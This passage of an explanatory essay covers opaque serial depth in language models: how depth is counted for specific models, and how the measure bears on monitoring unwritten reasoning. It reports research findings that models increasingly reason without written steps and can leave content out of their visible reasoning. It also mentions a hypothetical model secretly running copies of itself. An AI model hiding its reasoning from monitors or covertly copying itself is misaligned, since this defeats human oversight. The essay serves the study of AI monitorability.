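For example, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output takes nine steps. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel, adds the results in two rounds and applies the function, which takes four. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which takes three.

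For Gemma 3 1B, a model with 26 layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of

4,370 + 8 × log2 T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, log2 T is 15 and the depth is 4,490. This is an upper bound, because a shorter circuit might compute the same function. Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gave 5,728.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, revised the definition and got a much lower figure for the same model. They let each operation compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one operation can combine several of the earlier ones. In 22 of the layers, a token attends to at most 512 tokens, and the depth of each is 73. In the other four it can attend to the whole text, which adds six rounds of addition and makes the depth 79. Choosing the output token takes 32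 more steps:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Both papers use the same model, so a depth figure means little without the counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth.

Opaque serial depth depends even more on the rules for what counts as readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a model that drafts a block of text and revises it over up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from each round to the next. Its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. When they used the logit lens to reduce each vector to its eight most probable tokens, the model did as well as before on tests of ability. They take this as evidence that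 people can largely read what passes between rounds.

Sheffield and colleagues still class this design as having high opaque depth. They count a step as readable only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there during its initial training, and they doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace written reasoning. A company can apply their rule before training a model, but written reasoning still counts as readable under it even if later training makes that reasoning incomprehensible.

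Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the depth an architecture permits and doesn't measure how much an input uses. Gemma's bound is the same for easy and hard inputs of equal length. In a looped model, running the whole stack four times multiplies the depth by about four, but a token that stops after one loop uses only a quarter of that depth. The measure can also count computation irrelevant to reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers adds about 12,200 to the depth.

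A bound of this kind is therefore useful for comparing designs, but a monitor can't use it to choose which requests to check. It also matters more for some kinds of deception than others. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a model with low opaque depth would have to write down part of a long plan, such as one for secretly running copies of itself. A one-word lie fits into a single pass, so limiting opaque depth doesn't help expose it.

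### The growth of unwritten reasoning

Current models do more of this unwritten reasoning than earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

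According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

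More depth probably explains only part of this growth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the opaque depth of standard transformers would grow by about 22 percent a year if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Minutes of a student's time don't convert directly into layers, but a rise from 6 to 40 minutes suggests that models also use their layers more effectively.

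Unwritten reasoning has a firmer theoretical link to depth than lying does, because steps that depend on one another have to run in successive layers or loops. Researchers could test the link by giving a looped model problems with a known number of steps, forbidding written work, and comparing how many loops it runs on problems where its final answers are equally uncertain. Even if the result were clear, a monitor could infer from the loop count only that the model had done a lot of reasoning. To learn what the reasoning was about, the monitor would need a tool that reads intermediate results, such as the Jacobian lens.
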